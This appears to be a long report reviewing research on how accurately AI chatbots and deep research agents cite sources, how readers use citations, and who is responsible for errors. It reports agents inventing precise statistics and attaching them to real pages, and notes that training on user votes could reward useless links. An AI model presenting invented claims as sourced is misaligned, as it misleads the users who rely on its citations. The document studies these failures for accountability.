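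In the troponin study, 37% of the real papers that the agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had agents look for 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the articles before the researchers signed in to a university library and 82 afterward, while Claude Code found 15 before and 79 afterward. An agent without that access can still cite a paywalled article from its abstract or from another page's description, but it cannot check what the article reports.

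Tools can misjudge a source even when they have its full text. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked how central the weather pattern was to each. The tools correctly identified the 18 articles that dealt with it substantially, but they also put 40–79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing into the same group. A system that makes this mistake will cite an article as evidence on a subject the article barely discusses. However, two experts who read the tools' summaries of the literature found them largely accurate, though short on insight, so errors in judging single sources don't always carry over into the final text.

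### Losing the evidence between search and report

Deep research agents usually consist of several components that pass text to each other, and a fact or its citation can get lost between them. In AI-Q, a searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises their content, a researcher turns this into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence in the report back through these components. They first checked whether the sentence followed from the material the orchestrator had received and had kept the right citations. If so, they moved back one component and repeated the check until they found the error.

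Suppose the researcher correctly notes that the Harbour Pool opens at 6 a.m. on weekdays in July and cites lines 1 and 2. If the orchestrator repeats this but cites only line 1, the citation is incomplete. If it writes that the pool opens at 6 a.m. every day in July, it has invented the weekend hours, which the notice doesn't give. The orchestrator could also drop the citations altogether, or use a note that never had one.

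In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. But when Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each component, they found mistakes in only 31% of the orchestrator's sentences, compared with 71% of the researcher's. The orchestrator still accounts for most of the errors because it wrote all of the final text, while many of the researcher's sentences never reached the reports. The tracing also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, so it can miss an error that an earlier component made in the same sentence. The 84.7% figure alone could lead a builder to underestimate how much the researcher needs fixing.

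The most reliable components worked on one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had errors in 3.8% of cases, but its summaries of several pages had errors in 62.0%. MS-Agent, another open system, made mistakes in 0.9% of its summaries of single pages. Combining documents therefore seems to be the hard part, which fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that support fell as the number of tool calls rose. But the systems also used weaker models for some components than for others, and the study can't separate the effect of weaker models from that of combining documents.

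The systems also made different types of errors. Nearly all the errors that MS-Agent's orchestrator added concerned citations, and some citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a source. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the errors in final reports were inventions. The system often attached a made-up, precise statistic to a real page that didn't contain it. Citation recall on 20 questions was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The three ranked first, second and third among open systems on DeepResearch Bench's leaderboard in May 2026, so a high rank for report quality evidently doesn't show that a system's citations are good.

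Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Tested separately, the changes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and 69.6%, respectively, and left the reports' quality score almost unchanged. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so these gains of about 5 points could be partly chance. Both changes are still simple enough to be worth trying, and the first also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

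### How a model decides to cite

Even when a model is given only one document and cites it, the reason may not be that it used the document. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss examined what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, determines whether it cites. They asked it short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a document with the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the probability that it would start a citation after its answer.

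The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was the same in both runs. By that point, the model appears to have detected that the name also occurred in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the largest effects. One would expect them to matter most if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

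Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may be separate from the process that produces the answer. They didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two are separate. The result also comes from one small model, mostly with single-document prompts. Still, a model that relies so heavily on matching names could easily cite a page that is on the right subject but lacks the fact, which is the pattern in the table of commercial models above. It could also use a page without citing it, as Amani and colleagues observed.

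Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out of simple answers, and barely changed the answers themselves. But on harder questions that needed several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. This kind of adjustment is therefore a research tool for now. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

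A citation is faithful only if the model relied on the source it cites. The best-known figure on this comes from Wallat and colleagues, who report in their abstract that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. They measured this rate in the test with planted phrases described earlier, and only for relevant documents that the model had not cited before. The rate was 55% for documents the model had cited for something else, but only 12% for random documents. The 57% is therefore the rate at which a planted phrase misled the model in the condition where this happened most often, and it is weak evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

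Wallat and colleagues also propose a test that a builder can run without access to the model's internals. The builder changes the relevant fact in the cited document, and a faithful system should then change its answer or stop citing the document for that fact. For example, the builder could change the Harbour Pool's weekday opening time from 7 to 8 a.m. and ask about a Tuesday in March. If the system still answers "7 a.m." and cites the notice, it didn't take the time from the notice. The test is most revealing for common facts that the model has likely memorised, because it can most easily answer those without the document.

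## Whether citations reduce harm

Citation should reduce harm in two ways, by preventing errors and by helping readers catch them. The evidence for prevention is much stronger, though most of it concerns search rather than citation.

### Errors with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same hard questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming, with search on and off. Each conversation had three turns, with another model asking the follow-up questions. The prompts told the tested models to cite sources for their facts. A judge model checked a sample of claims against the cited sources, reading the full text where it could. The table shows the share of claims that failed, except for programming, where it shows the share of responses with an error.

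| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with law.

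These averages probably overstate how much search reduced false statements. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or if the source didn't contain the claim, so a true claim with a bad reference counted as a hallucination. Without search, the models had to recall references from memory. The programming results avoid this problem because the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist. On those questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate halved with search, while Opus 4.5's rose slightly, possibly by chance.

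Search was most effective at preventing wrong references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share with content that the source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this smaller reduction to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found. They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers, which are harder to report correctly.

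The benefit of search depends on the questions. Fan and colleagues chose difficult ones because models already do well on older tests. GPT-5 with thinking and search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the maximum possible given the errors in the test. On LongFact, which covers well-documented topics, GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% without search, so search can prevent few errors there.

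Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a study of commercial research tools for lawyers. The study tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, all of which search legal documents before answering. Thomson Reuters had told customers that this method avoids hallucinations, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools nevertheless hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

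The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on its own. But search wasn't the only difference between them and GPT-4, so the study can't show how much search contributed. Their makers have also had two years to improve them.

### Separating search from visible citations

HalluHard instructed models to cite sources both with and without search access, so search explains the improvement. It is less clear whether citing makes a model more accurate. In the February 2026 news test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the six chatbots but ranked third in accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources second most often and ranked fifth. The correlation between citing and accuracy was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant, although six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate link.

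Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, come closest to testing search without visible citations. They ran a website where people asked two anonymous models a question and voted for the better answer. One experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search, with citations hidden so that links couldn't sway the votes. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without won 156, with 245 ties. For factual questions, however, voters significantly preferred the version with search. Votes don't measure accuracy, but this suggests that search improves factual answers even if the reader never sees a link. Any further benefit from the link depends on how the reader uses it.

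### How often readers open a source

Most readers don't open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits to those pages. Few readers would therefore notice that the linked sources often don't fully support Google's summaries. The 1% figure is also relevant to the legal argument that users can check an answer for themselves.

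People also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary was present, on 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference remained after they accounted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. The 1% rate of clicks on links in the summaries may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries weeks after the searches.

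A randomised experiment confirms that Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had about 1,000 people install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some of them, the extension silently removed the overviews from Google's results. On searches that would have produced an overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a drop of 38% (39.8% in the researchers' later ProMarket article). Removing the overviews didn't change how satisfied people were with their searches. A summary with links can lead people to read fewer sources than a plain list of results would.

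People leave ChatGPT for another site less often than they leave Google. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In July 2025, only 1.3% of messages to ChatGPT led to such a visit. Many of those messages, such as requests to rewrite an email, needed no source, so the rate for answers with citations is probably higher.

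Readers may also click a citation for reasons other than checking a claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examines usage records from Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. The average click rate on links was 5.5% in reports that a judge model rated as high quality and 3.8% in low-quality ones. Researchers probably clicked to read more about something useful, because if they had clicked mainly to check doubtful statements, one would expect a higher rate in the low-quality reports.

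People describe their checking habits more favourably than the browsing data suggests. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly. Almost 95% reported verifying answers some of the time, and looking at the AI's sources was among their most common methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict the browsing data, since someone who checks one answer in a hundred also checks some of the time.

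### What citations do to trust

Citations may make an answer look more reliable even to readers who don't open the links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

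The paper's abstract reports that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In the statistical analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13 over no citations. With around 870 answers in the random group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The 0.27 gap between random and valid citations is hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, which they did for 9.8% of answers. For the rest, random and valid citations looked identical. The gap is too large to have come from the few answers that people checked, so the two groups probably differed by chance. If so, the 0.39 for having citations is also less certain than it looks.

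Ding and colleagues also found that people had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked. People may have checked the answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking lowered trust. Seeing a random link didn't reduce their trust in later answers.

Miroyan and colleagues used about 12,000 votes from Search Arena to estimate which features help an answer win, and found that more citations helped. They then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their statements had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters hardly distinguished between them. This is a correlation, and longer answers also won more often. Still, training a model on such votes could reward it for adding useless links. WebGPT's reward for convincing references has the same weakness.

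Warren and colleagues tested first impressions on a larger scale by showing 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons, a confidence label or neither. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg for the blood pressure drug labetalol, five times the correct dose. On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Answers with source icons scored 3.79, which wasn't significantly different from the other versions. Nobody could open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment shows only that icons alone had little effect and that people struggled to spot errors.

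### Whether sources change decisions

Trust ratings don't show whether people act on a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own final answer. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

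| Theta's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources helped in all four rows. With sources, people followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which is better than a general rise or fall in trust. Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more often, whether they were right or wrong.

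The conditions were favourable, however. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many in the products described earlier. Participants clicked at least one link in 25.8% of the tasks with links, far more often than people do on Google. The questions were also hard enough that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study could answer them unaided. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make answers look more trustworthy without helping anyone.

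Some of the benefit may also depend on the contrast between answers with sources and answers without them. In the exit survey, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. Users of a product that attaches links to every answer wouldn't get that warning.

### Adding up the effects

A simple formula combines fewer errors, added trust and checking:

harm ∝ e × r × (1 − c × d)

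Here e is the share of statements that are wrong, r is the share of those that readers would rely on without checking, c is the share of readers who check, and d is the chance that a check reveals the error. A wrong statement does harm if a reader relies on it and no check catches it. The formula treats all errors as equally serious.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link for 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources. They followed 63.0% of these answers, compared with 75.8% of those whose links they didn't open. If they would have followed both groups at the same rate without checking, opening a link prevented only about one in six of the errors they would otherwise have made on the answers they checked, even with good sources one click away. Overall, people followed 72.6% of wrong answers with sources and 80.5% of those without. More than half of that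 difference came from people relying less on answers they hadn't checked. These estimates are rough, because the people who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how citations can lower or raise harm.

| Illustrative case | e | r | c | d | Harmful errors per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search and no citations | 10% | 50% | 0% | – | 50 |
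| Search and citations | 6% | 60% | 2% | 50% | 36 |
| Citations added, errors unchanged | 10% | 60% | 2% | 50% | 59 |
| The same, with careful readers | 10% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 42 |

In the second row, harm falls because search has removed four errors in ten, even though readers trust the system more and rarely check it. In the third row, the system has the same citations but no fewer errors, and harm rises because the added trust outweighs the checking. The fourth row could describe lawyers who open half the cases cited to them.

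When citations don't reduce errors, harm falls only if reliance grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − c × d). That limit is a rise of 1% in the third row and about 4% with the values from the experiment. The limit is much higher when search reduces errors. In the second row, reliance could rise by about two thirds, from 50% to 84%, before harm returned to its original level.

None of these experiments found a rise in reliance as large as the one in the third row, so that row describes a risk rather than a documented result. Trust ratings rose only a little, and in the one experiment that measured decisions, people relied less on wrong answers. A large rise in reliance is most plausible where search doesn't improve the answers, as with GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

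The formula leaves out several things. If the source itself is wrong, opening it only confirms the error, so d is close to zero. Readers who check are often those who already had doubts, so their checks prevent less harm than the formula suggests. Readers may also check more when an error would do more harm. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% gave high stakes as a reason for checking. The formula also counts only harm, so a system that nobody believes would score well. A deployer therefore also has to measure how often people reject right answers.

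### Choosing what to display

The formula suggests making checks easier, making errors more visible, and reducing reliance on the statements most likely to be wrong.

Showing the quoted passage beside the claim should increase checking the most, because the reader doesn't have to leave the page. The eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links, and drop-down panels to pop-ups. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people engaged more with evidence in drop-down panels. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar design for chatbots that analyse website traffic, in which hovering over a claim shows the steps that produced it. In two experiments, this seemed to help people judge claims in line with the evidence, but the researchers measured perceptions, not decisions.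 However, a quotation that leaves out an exception could reassure readers who would otherwise have opened the source.

The source should be visible without an extra tap. Chapekis and colleagues note that Google's summaries may show no sources on a phone until the user expands them. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, since people opened links slightly less often when an explanation was present. Most systems should still keep the explanation. With sources alone, people answered correctly more often when Theta was wrong (31.8% compared with 23.1%) but less often when it was right (73.4% compared with 79.9%). On these figures, keeping the explanation leads to more correct answers if the system is right more than about 57% of the time.

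None of the experiments above varied whether the source's date was visible. The case for printing the date is therefore only that it should help readers notice outdated facts and that it takes little space.

Marking unsupported sentences can make readers rely less on the text most likely to be wrong, but it may also lead them to reject true statements. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages had both effects. In their own experiment, a low-confidence label reduced perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62, about equally for right and wrong answers.

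The value of a mark therefore depends on how well it picks out errors. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are wrong, and readers rely on 60% of unmarked statements but only 30% of marked ones. If the program marks 8 of the wrong statements and 12 of the right ones, the number of wrong statements that readers rely on falls from 6 to 3.6, and the number of right ones falls from 54 to 50.4. That would usually be worthwhile, but random marks would reduce both numbers by the same proportion.

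A plain label such as "no source found" is easier to interpret than a percentage. Some interviewees thought a confidence score meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified its answer.

Showing fewer links gives readers less to sort through, but it may also make them less likely to check any. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, since readers are more likely to move the mouse over a citation by chance when there are five. Trust was almost the same in both groups. A builder should therefore remove links that don't support the statement instead of limiting their number. The Search Arena votes suggest that readers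 won't separate supporting links from the others themselves.

A deployer can test any of these displays with the method Kim and colleagues used. The deployer shows users some answers it knows to be wrong, in either the old or the new display, and records how many they follow. The test should also include right answers, and the deployer should correct the wrong ones afterwards. Detecting a fall from 78% to 68% in the share of wrong answers that users follow takes about 310 independent judgements of wrong answers for each display, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Clicks and trust ratings are easier to collect, but either can rise even if users still act on just as many errors.

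## Dividing the work between developers, data providers and deployers

A deployer can change how its chatbot displays sources, but it can't retrain the model or correct a ministry's website. For many of the faults described so far, the organisation that could prevent the fault is not the one most likely to notice it. The table lists what each party can do.

| Fault | Model developer | Data provider | Deployer |
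|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Prevents it by having software copy the links | Can confirm that it never published the page | Detects it with a link check and deletes the citation |
| Unsupported statement | Prevents some through training and better search tools | Detects misreporting of its own pages, if it looks | Detects it by sampling and withdraws the answer |
| Outdated source | Refreshes any index it runs | Prevents it by marking or redirecting old pages | Corrects it by updating its own store of documents |
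| False source | Ranks unreliable sites lower | Prevents and corrects it, if honest | Prevents much of it with an approved list |
| Missing date | Keeps the date attached to the text | Prevents it by dating every page | Detects it and displays "date unknown" |
| Misleading display | Prevents it in its own apps | Can only complain | Prevents and corrects it in its own product |

One company can hold more than one of the roles of developer, data provider and deployer. Google trains the Gemini models, runs the search index and displays the AI Overviews. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, added in November 2026, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. A clinic that uses one depends on OpenAI for both the model and the search.

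### Who can act on each fault

Whoever runs the search, usually the developer, can prevent most invented links by having software copy the addresses from the results. A deployer that buys the model and search together can still check the links and delete those that fail. Only the publisher knows for certain that it never ran an article, but it may not learn that a model invented one until a reader asks for it.

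Deployers have less power over unsupported statements. A better prompt helps, as the medical test by Zhang and colleagues showed, but how a model cites sources depends largely on its training. A customer who upgraded from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 could have measured the drop in supported statements but could not have fixed the model. Deployers can detect unsupported statements more easily than anyone else because they have both the questions and the answers. A newspaper has neither, and learns that a chatbot has misreported an article only if someone complains or its own staff test the chatbot.

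The publisher is usually the first to know that a page has gone out of date. It can redirect the old address or put a notice at the top of the page. If it does neither, the deployer has to find out another way. A developer can revisit pages more often if it runs the index, but it can't refresh the copies in a customer's store.

A source's date also comes from its publisher. Even when the publisher supplies one, readers see it only if the developer's software passes it along with the text and the deployer displays it.

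If a cited page is false, an honest publisher can correct it for every later reader, but the operators of the Pravda network won't. Developers and deployers rarely know whether each statement on a page is true, so they have to judge sites by their record. This is easier for the deployer, whose list of sites covers one subject, than for the developer, whose ranking has to cover every subject.

Whoever builds the user interface is responsible for deciding how to display citations and for testing whether the display misleads readers. Anthropic's citation function, for example, returns the quotation and its position, and the customer decides whether readers see them. Publishers control neither the display nor the testing, even though their names may appear beside invented claims.

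### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so a developer that trains for high scores on them works against this ranking.

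OpenAI wants the model to express doubt whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could harm someone's finances or health. It lists outdated information as one reason for doubt. On disputed topics, it wants the model to describe the main views with "citations when appropriate". That phrase doesn't set a standard for whether the cited page supports the statement.

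In one of OpenAI's examples, the bad answer gives Paraguay's current population as 6,109,644, from the 2022 census. The good answer uses a web search and gives about 6,972,807 "as of January 8, 2025", from Worldometer's version of United Nations data. Searching and including a date are both good practice, but the second figure is 14% higher, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years, so at least one figure is probably wrong. The older figure is a national census count, while the newer one is an estimate from a site that repackages other people's data. A careful answer would give both and explain the difference.

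Deployers, meaning the customers who build on a company's models, can weaken these rules. (OpenAI calls them "developers" and Anthropic calls them "operators".) OpenAI classes the advice on uncertainty as a guideline, which context alone can override, so a deployer that tells the model to sound confident may unintentionally stop it from hedging. The default against lying is firmer, but an explicit instruction from the deployer can still override it, although OpenAI warns that misleading people with the answers may violate its usage policies.

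According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision of the document clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification addresses the trouble chatbots had with false details in the February news test by Suzgun and colleagues.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Amanda Askell with large parts by Joe Carlsmith, plays a direct role in training. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. They also rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. Their honesty section has no separate rule on citations, but this standard arguably covers them, because a link after a sentence implies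 that the page contains the claim, even if the model never opened the page. Deployers can give Claude another name and restrict its subjects, but they can't have it give users false information that could deceive them.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they want their models to behave but don't guarantee that they will. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" and present tests that measure how closely models follow it. Anthropic promises to disclose Claude's departures from the constitution, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A published rule isn't evidence that a model follows it, so an assessor still has to measure behaviour. CJR reported that in the Tow Center's test of February 2025, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles,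 signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Newer models may well do better.

### What the terms pass on

Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible" for Claude when explaining why the model should trust Anthropic more than its customers. This is not a promise to compensate anyone. In the same passage, Anthropic states that customers who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to the end users of products built on Claude.

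Anthropic's *Usage policy update* requires extra safeguards, such as human oversight and disclosure of AI use, when Claude is used for legal, financial or employment matters, but only if consumers see the output. An accountancy firm's internal research tool would probably be exempt, though a wrong answer could still harm the firm's clients.

Terms like these require a review without providing the means to do it. An employee who sees only a fluent answer and a working link will miss most unsupported statements. For the review to be useful, the deployer has to give the employee the quoted passage, its date and enough time to read it.

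### What publishers control, and what they complain of

A publisher decides what its pages contain, when to correct them and whether to date them. A journal can attach a retraction notice and send it to the databases that record retractions. According to Silvello, a proper reference to a data set needs the creator, title, version, a persistent identifier and access information. Providers often leave some of this out. If the version number is missing, a deployer can't make up for it, and a reader who later looks up a cited figure may find a different number.

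Publishers cannot control how a model paraphrases their text, which is the main complaint from news organisations. The BBC has found that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. The cited publisher's reputation makes the error more credible, and the publisher shares the blame for it. In CJR's early 2025 test, DeepSeek attributed 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. The later assessment by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC suggests that the complaint was still justified in October 2025.

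Publishers can block AI crawlers or license their content, but neither has worked well. Blocking leaves copies of their articles on other sites. Although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. Blocking can also remove a publisher from ordinary search results, because Microsoft's Copilot uses the same crawler as Bing. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and gave no link for that one. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, said that accurate results were the intention but that neither company had committed to 100% accuracy.

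In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has now given publishers some rights against Google. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google must also explain publicly how it ensures and measures the factuality of these features. Publishers can withhold their pages from Google's AI products, and Google may not rank them lower in ordinary search results for doing so. Google also may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere, a rule meant to prevent cases like that of the Yahoo copy.

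The CMA's attribution rule lets Google weigh attribution against user experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, and it sets no minimum accuracy. The rule covers search features but not the Gemini assistant, although publishers' right to withhold content covers both. Google must also give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search. Those figures could show a newspaper how often people clicked, but not which statements Google placed next to the paper's name.

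Most of the rules took effect on 3 December 2026, and control over individual pages follows three months later. In August, the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) noted that Google had begun introducing parts of the control. It is too early to know whether attribution has improved.

Public bodies are in a different position from newspapers, because they exist partly to inform people and lose no advertising revenue when a chatbot does it for them. Numiko's *Do public bodies have a duty to ensure LLM answers are correct?* argues that they should admit AI crawlers, put clear timestamps on pages that change often, and test the main chatbots after every significant change of policy. Numiko sells such services, but the advice is sensible. It also points out that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, blocks AI crawlers by default on new domains, so a council could be preventing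 chatbots from reading its corrections without having decided to.

### What deployers decide

The deployer decides which sources to approve, how often to refresh them, how many answers to sample, how to handle complaints and when a person must review an answer. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comment on two conflicting rulings, recommends that providers and deployers be able to trace an answer to its sources, investigate well-founded complaints, and correct or suppress wrong answers. To trace an answer months later, the deployer must have stored the question, the answer and the exact text the model read, because the live page may have changed.

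The refresh schedule should depend on how quickly a page's facts change and how much harm an error would do. A council's history page can be refreshed once a year, but its benefit rates need refreshing more often. Each source also needs a named person who hears about changes before the public does, because a program that detects changes to a page may miss that a new page elsewhere has replaced it.

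### A benefits chatbot and a superseded page

Suppose a council runs a chatbot that answers questions about a national heating grant, which is only available to people with savings below a limit. The grant, dates and figures in this example are invented.

| Date | Event | Who could have prevented or caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The council's program copies the ministry's page, which gives a limit of £6,000 | Nobody, because the page is still correct |
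| 6 April | The limit rises to £8,000. The ministry publishes a new page and leaves the old one online, unmarked | The ministry, by redirecting the old page |
| 7 April | The council's benefits staff start using the new limit | The council, by asking the chatbot a test question |
| 2 May | A resident with £7,000 in savings asks about the grant. The chatbot cites the old page and tells her she can't get it | The developer, but only if the model noticed the page's age and warned her |
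| 18 June | The program makes its 90-day refresh and copies the old page again | The council, by searching for a replacement page |

If 20 people a day ask about the limit, the chatbot gives about 1,460 wrong answers in the 73 days between the change and the refresh. If the ministry had edited the original page, a daily refresh would have limited the wrong answers to about 20. But the ministry published a new page, so no refresh schedule helps, and the errors continue after 18 June.

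The council's quality checks could easily miss an outdated savings limit. Suppose its chatbot makes 1,000 statements a day, and each month staff check whether the cited pages support a random sample of 400. About eight of those will concern the savings limit, and all eight will pass because the old page does support them. To catch the error, a reviewer has to compare the answer with the rule now in force. Employees handling complaints have to do the same, because if they only open the citation and find £6,000 on an official page, they may close the case with the error uncorrected.

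If the chatbot tells someone they qualify, they will apply, and the benefits office will catch any mistake. But someone wrongly told that they don't qualify will probably give up without complaining. The council should therefore have a person review answers that tell people they don't qualify or, more cheaply, have the chatbot explain the rule and always offer a way to apply or contact the benefits office. Any sample for human review should include more answers that say no than a random sample would.

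Once someone notices the error, the council can remove the old page from its store within minutes. It then needs to search its records for every answer since 6 April that cited the page, contact the people it can identify and post a correction for the rest. It should also tell the ministry, since other chatbots will be citing the same page. The developer can do almost nothing at this stage, because its model correctly reported the document it received, and a model that departed from official pages would introduce other errors.

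### Where the main burden should lie

Some people think users should be responsible for catching errors. Howard told the Tow Center that if any consumer expects free AI products to be completely accurate, "then shame on them". Users do know some things that nobody else does, such as their own circumstances and how a mistake would affect them. It is also reasonable to ask professionals to verify answers, since a lawyer, for example, is trained to read a cited case. But the same advice does little to protect everyone else. If the resident with £7,000 opens the link, she finds a government page that agrees with the chatbot. Checking works when the source is right and the reader can understand it, and few readers check in any case.

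Numiko places much of the burden on the institutions responsible for the facts, though it accepts that AI companies have obligations too. This is right for dates and superseded pages, because the ministry could have prevented the same error in every chatbot in the country with one redirect. It doesn't work for paraphrase, since the *Chronicle* supplied its articles under a partnership and still got one in ten. Small publishers would also be doing unpaid work for companies whose products reduce their traffic, and the best-organised suppliers of text for chatbots include propaganda networks.

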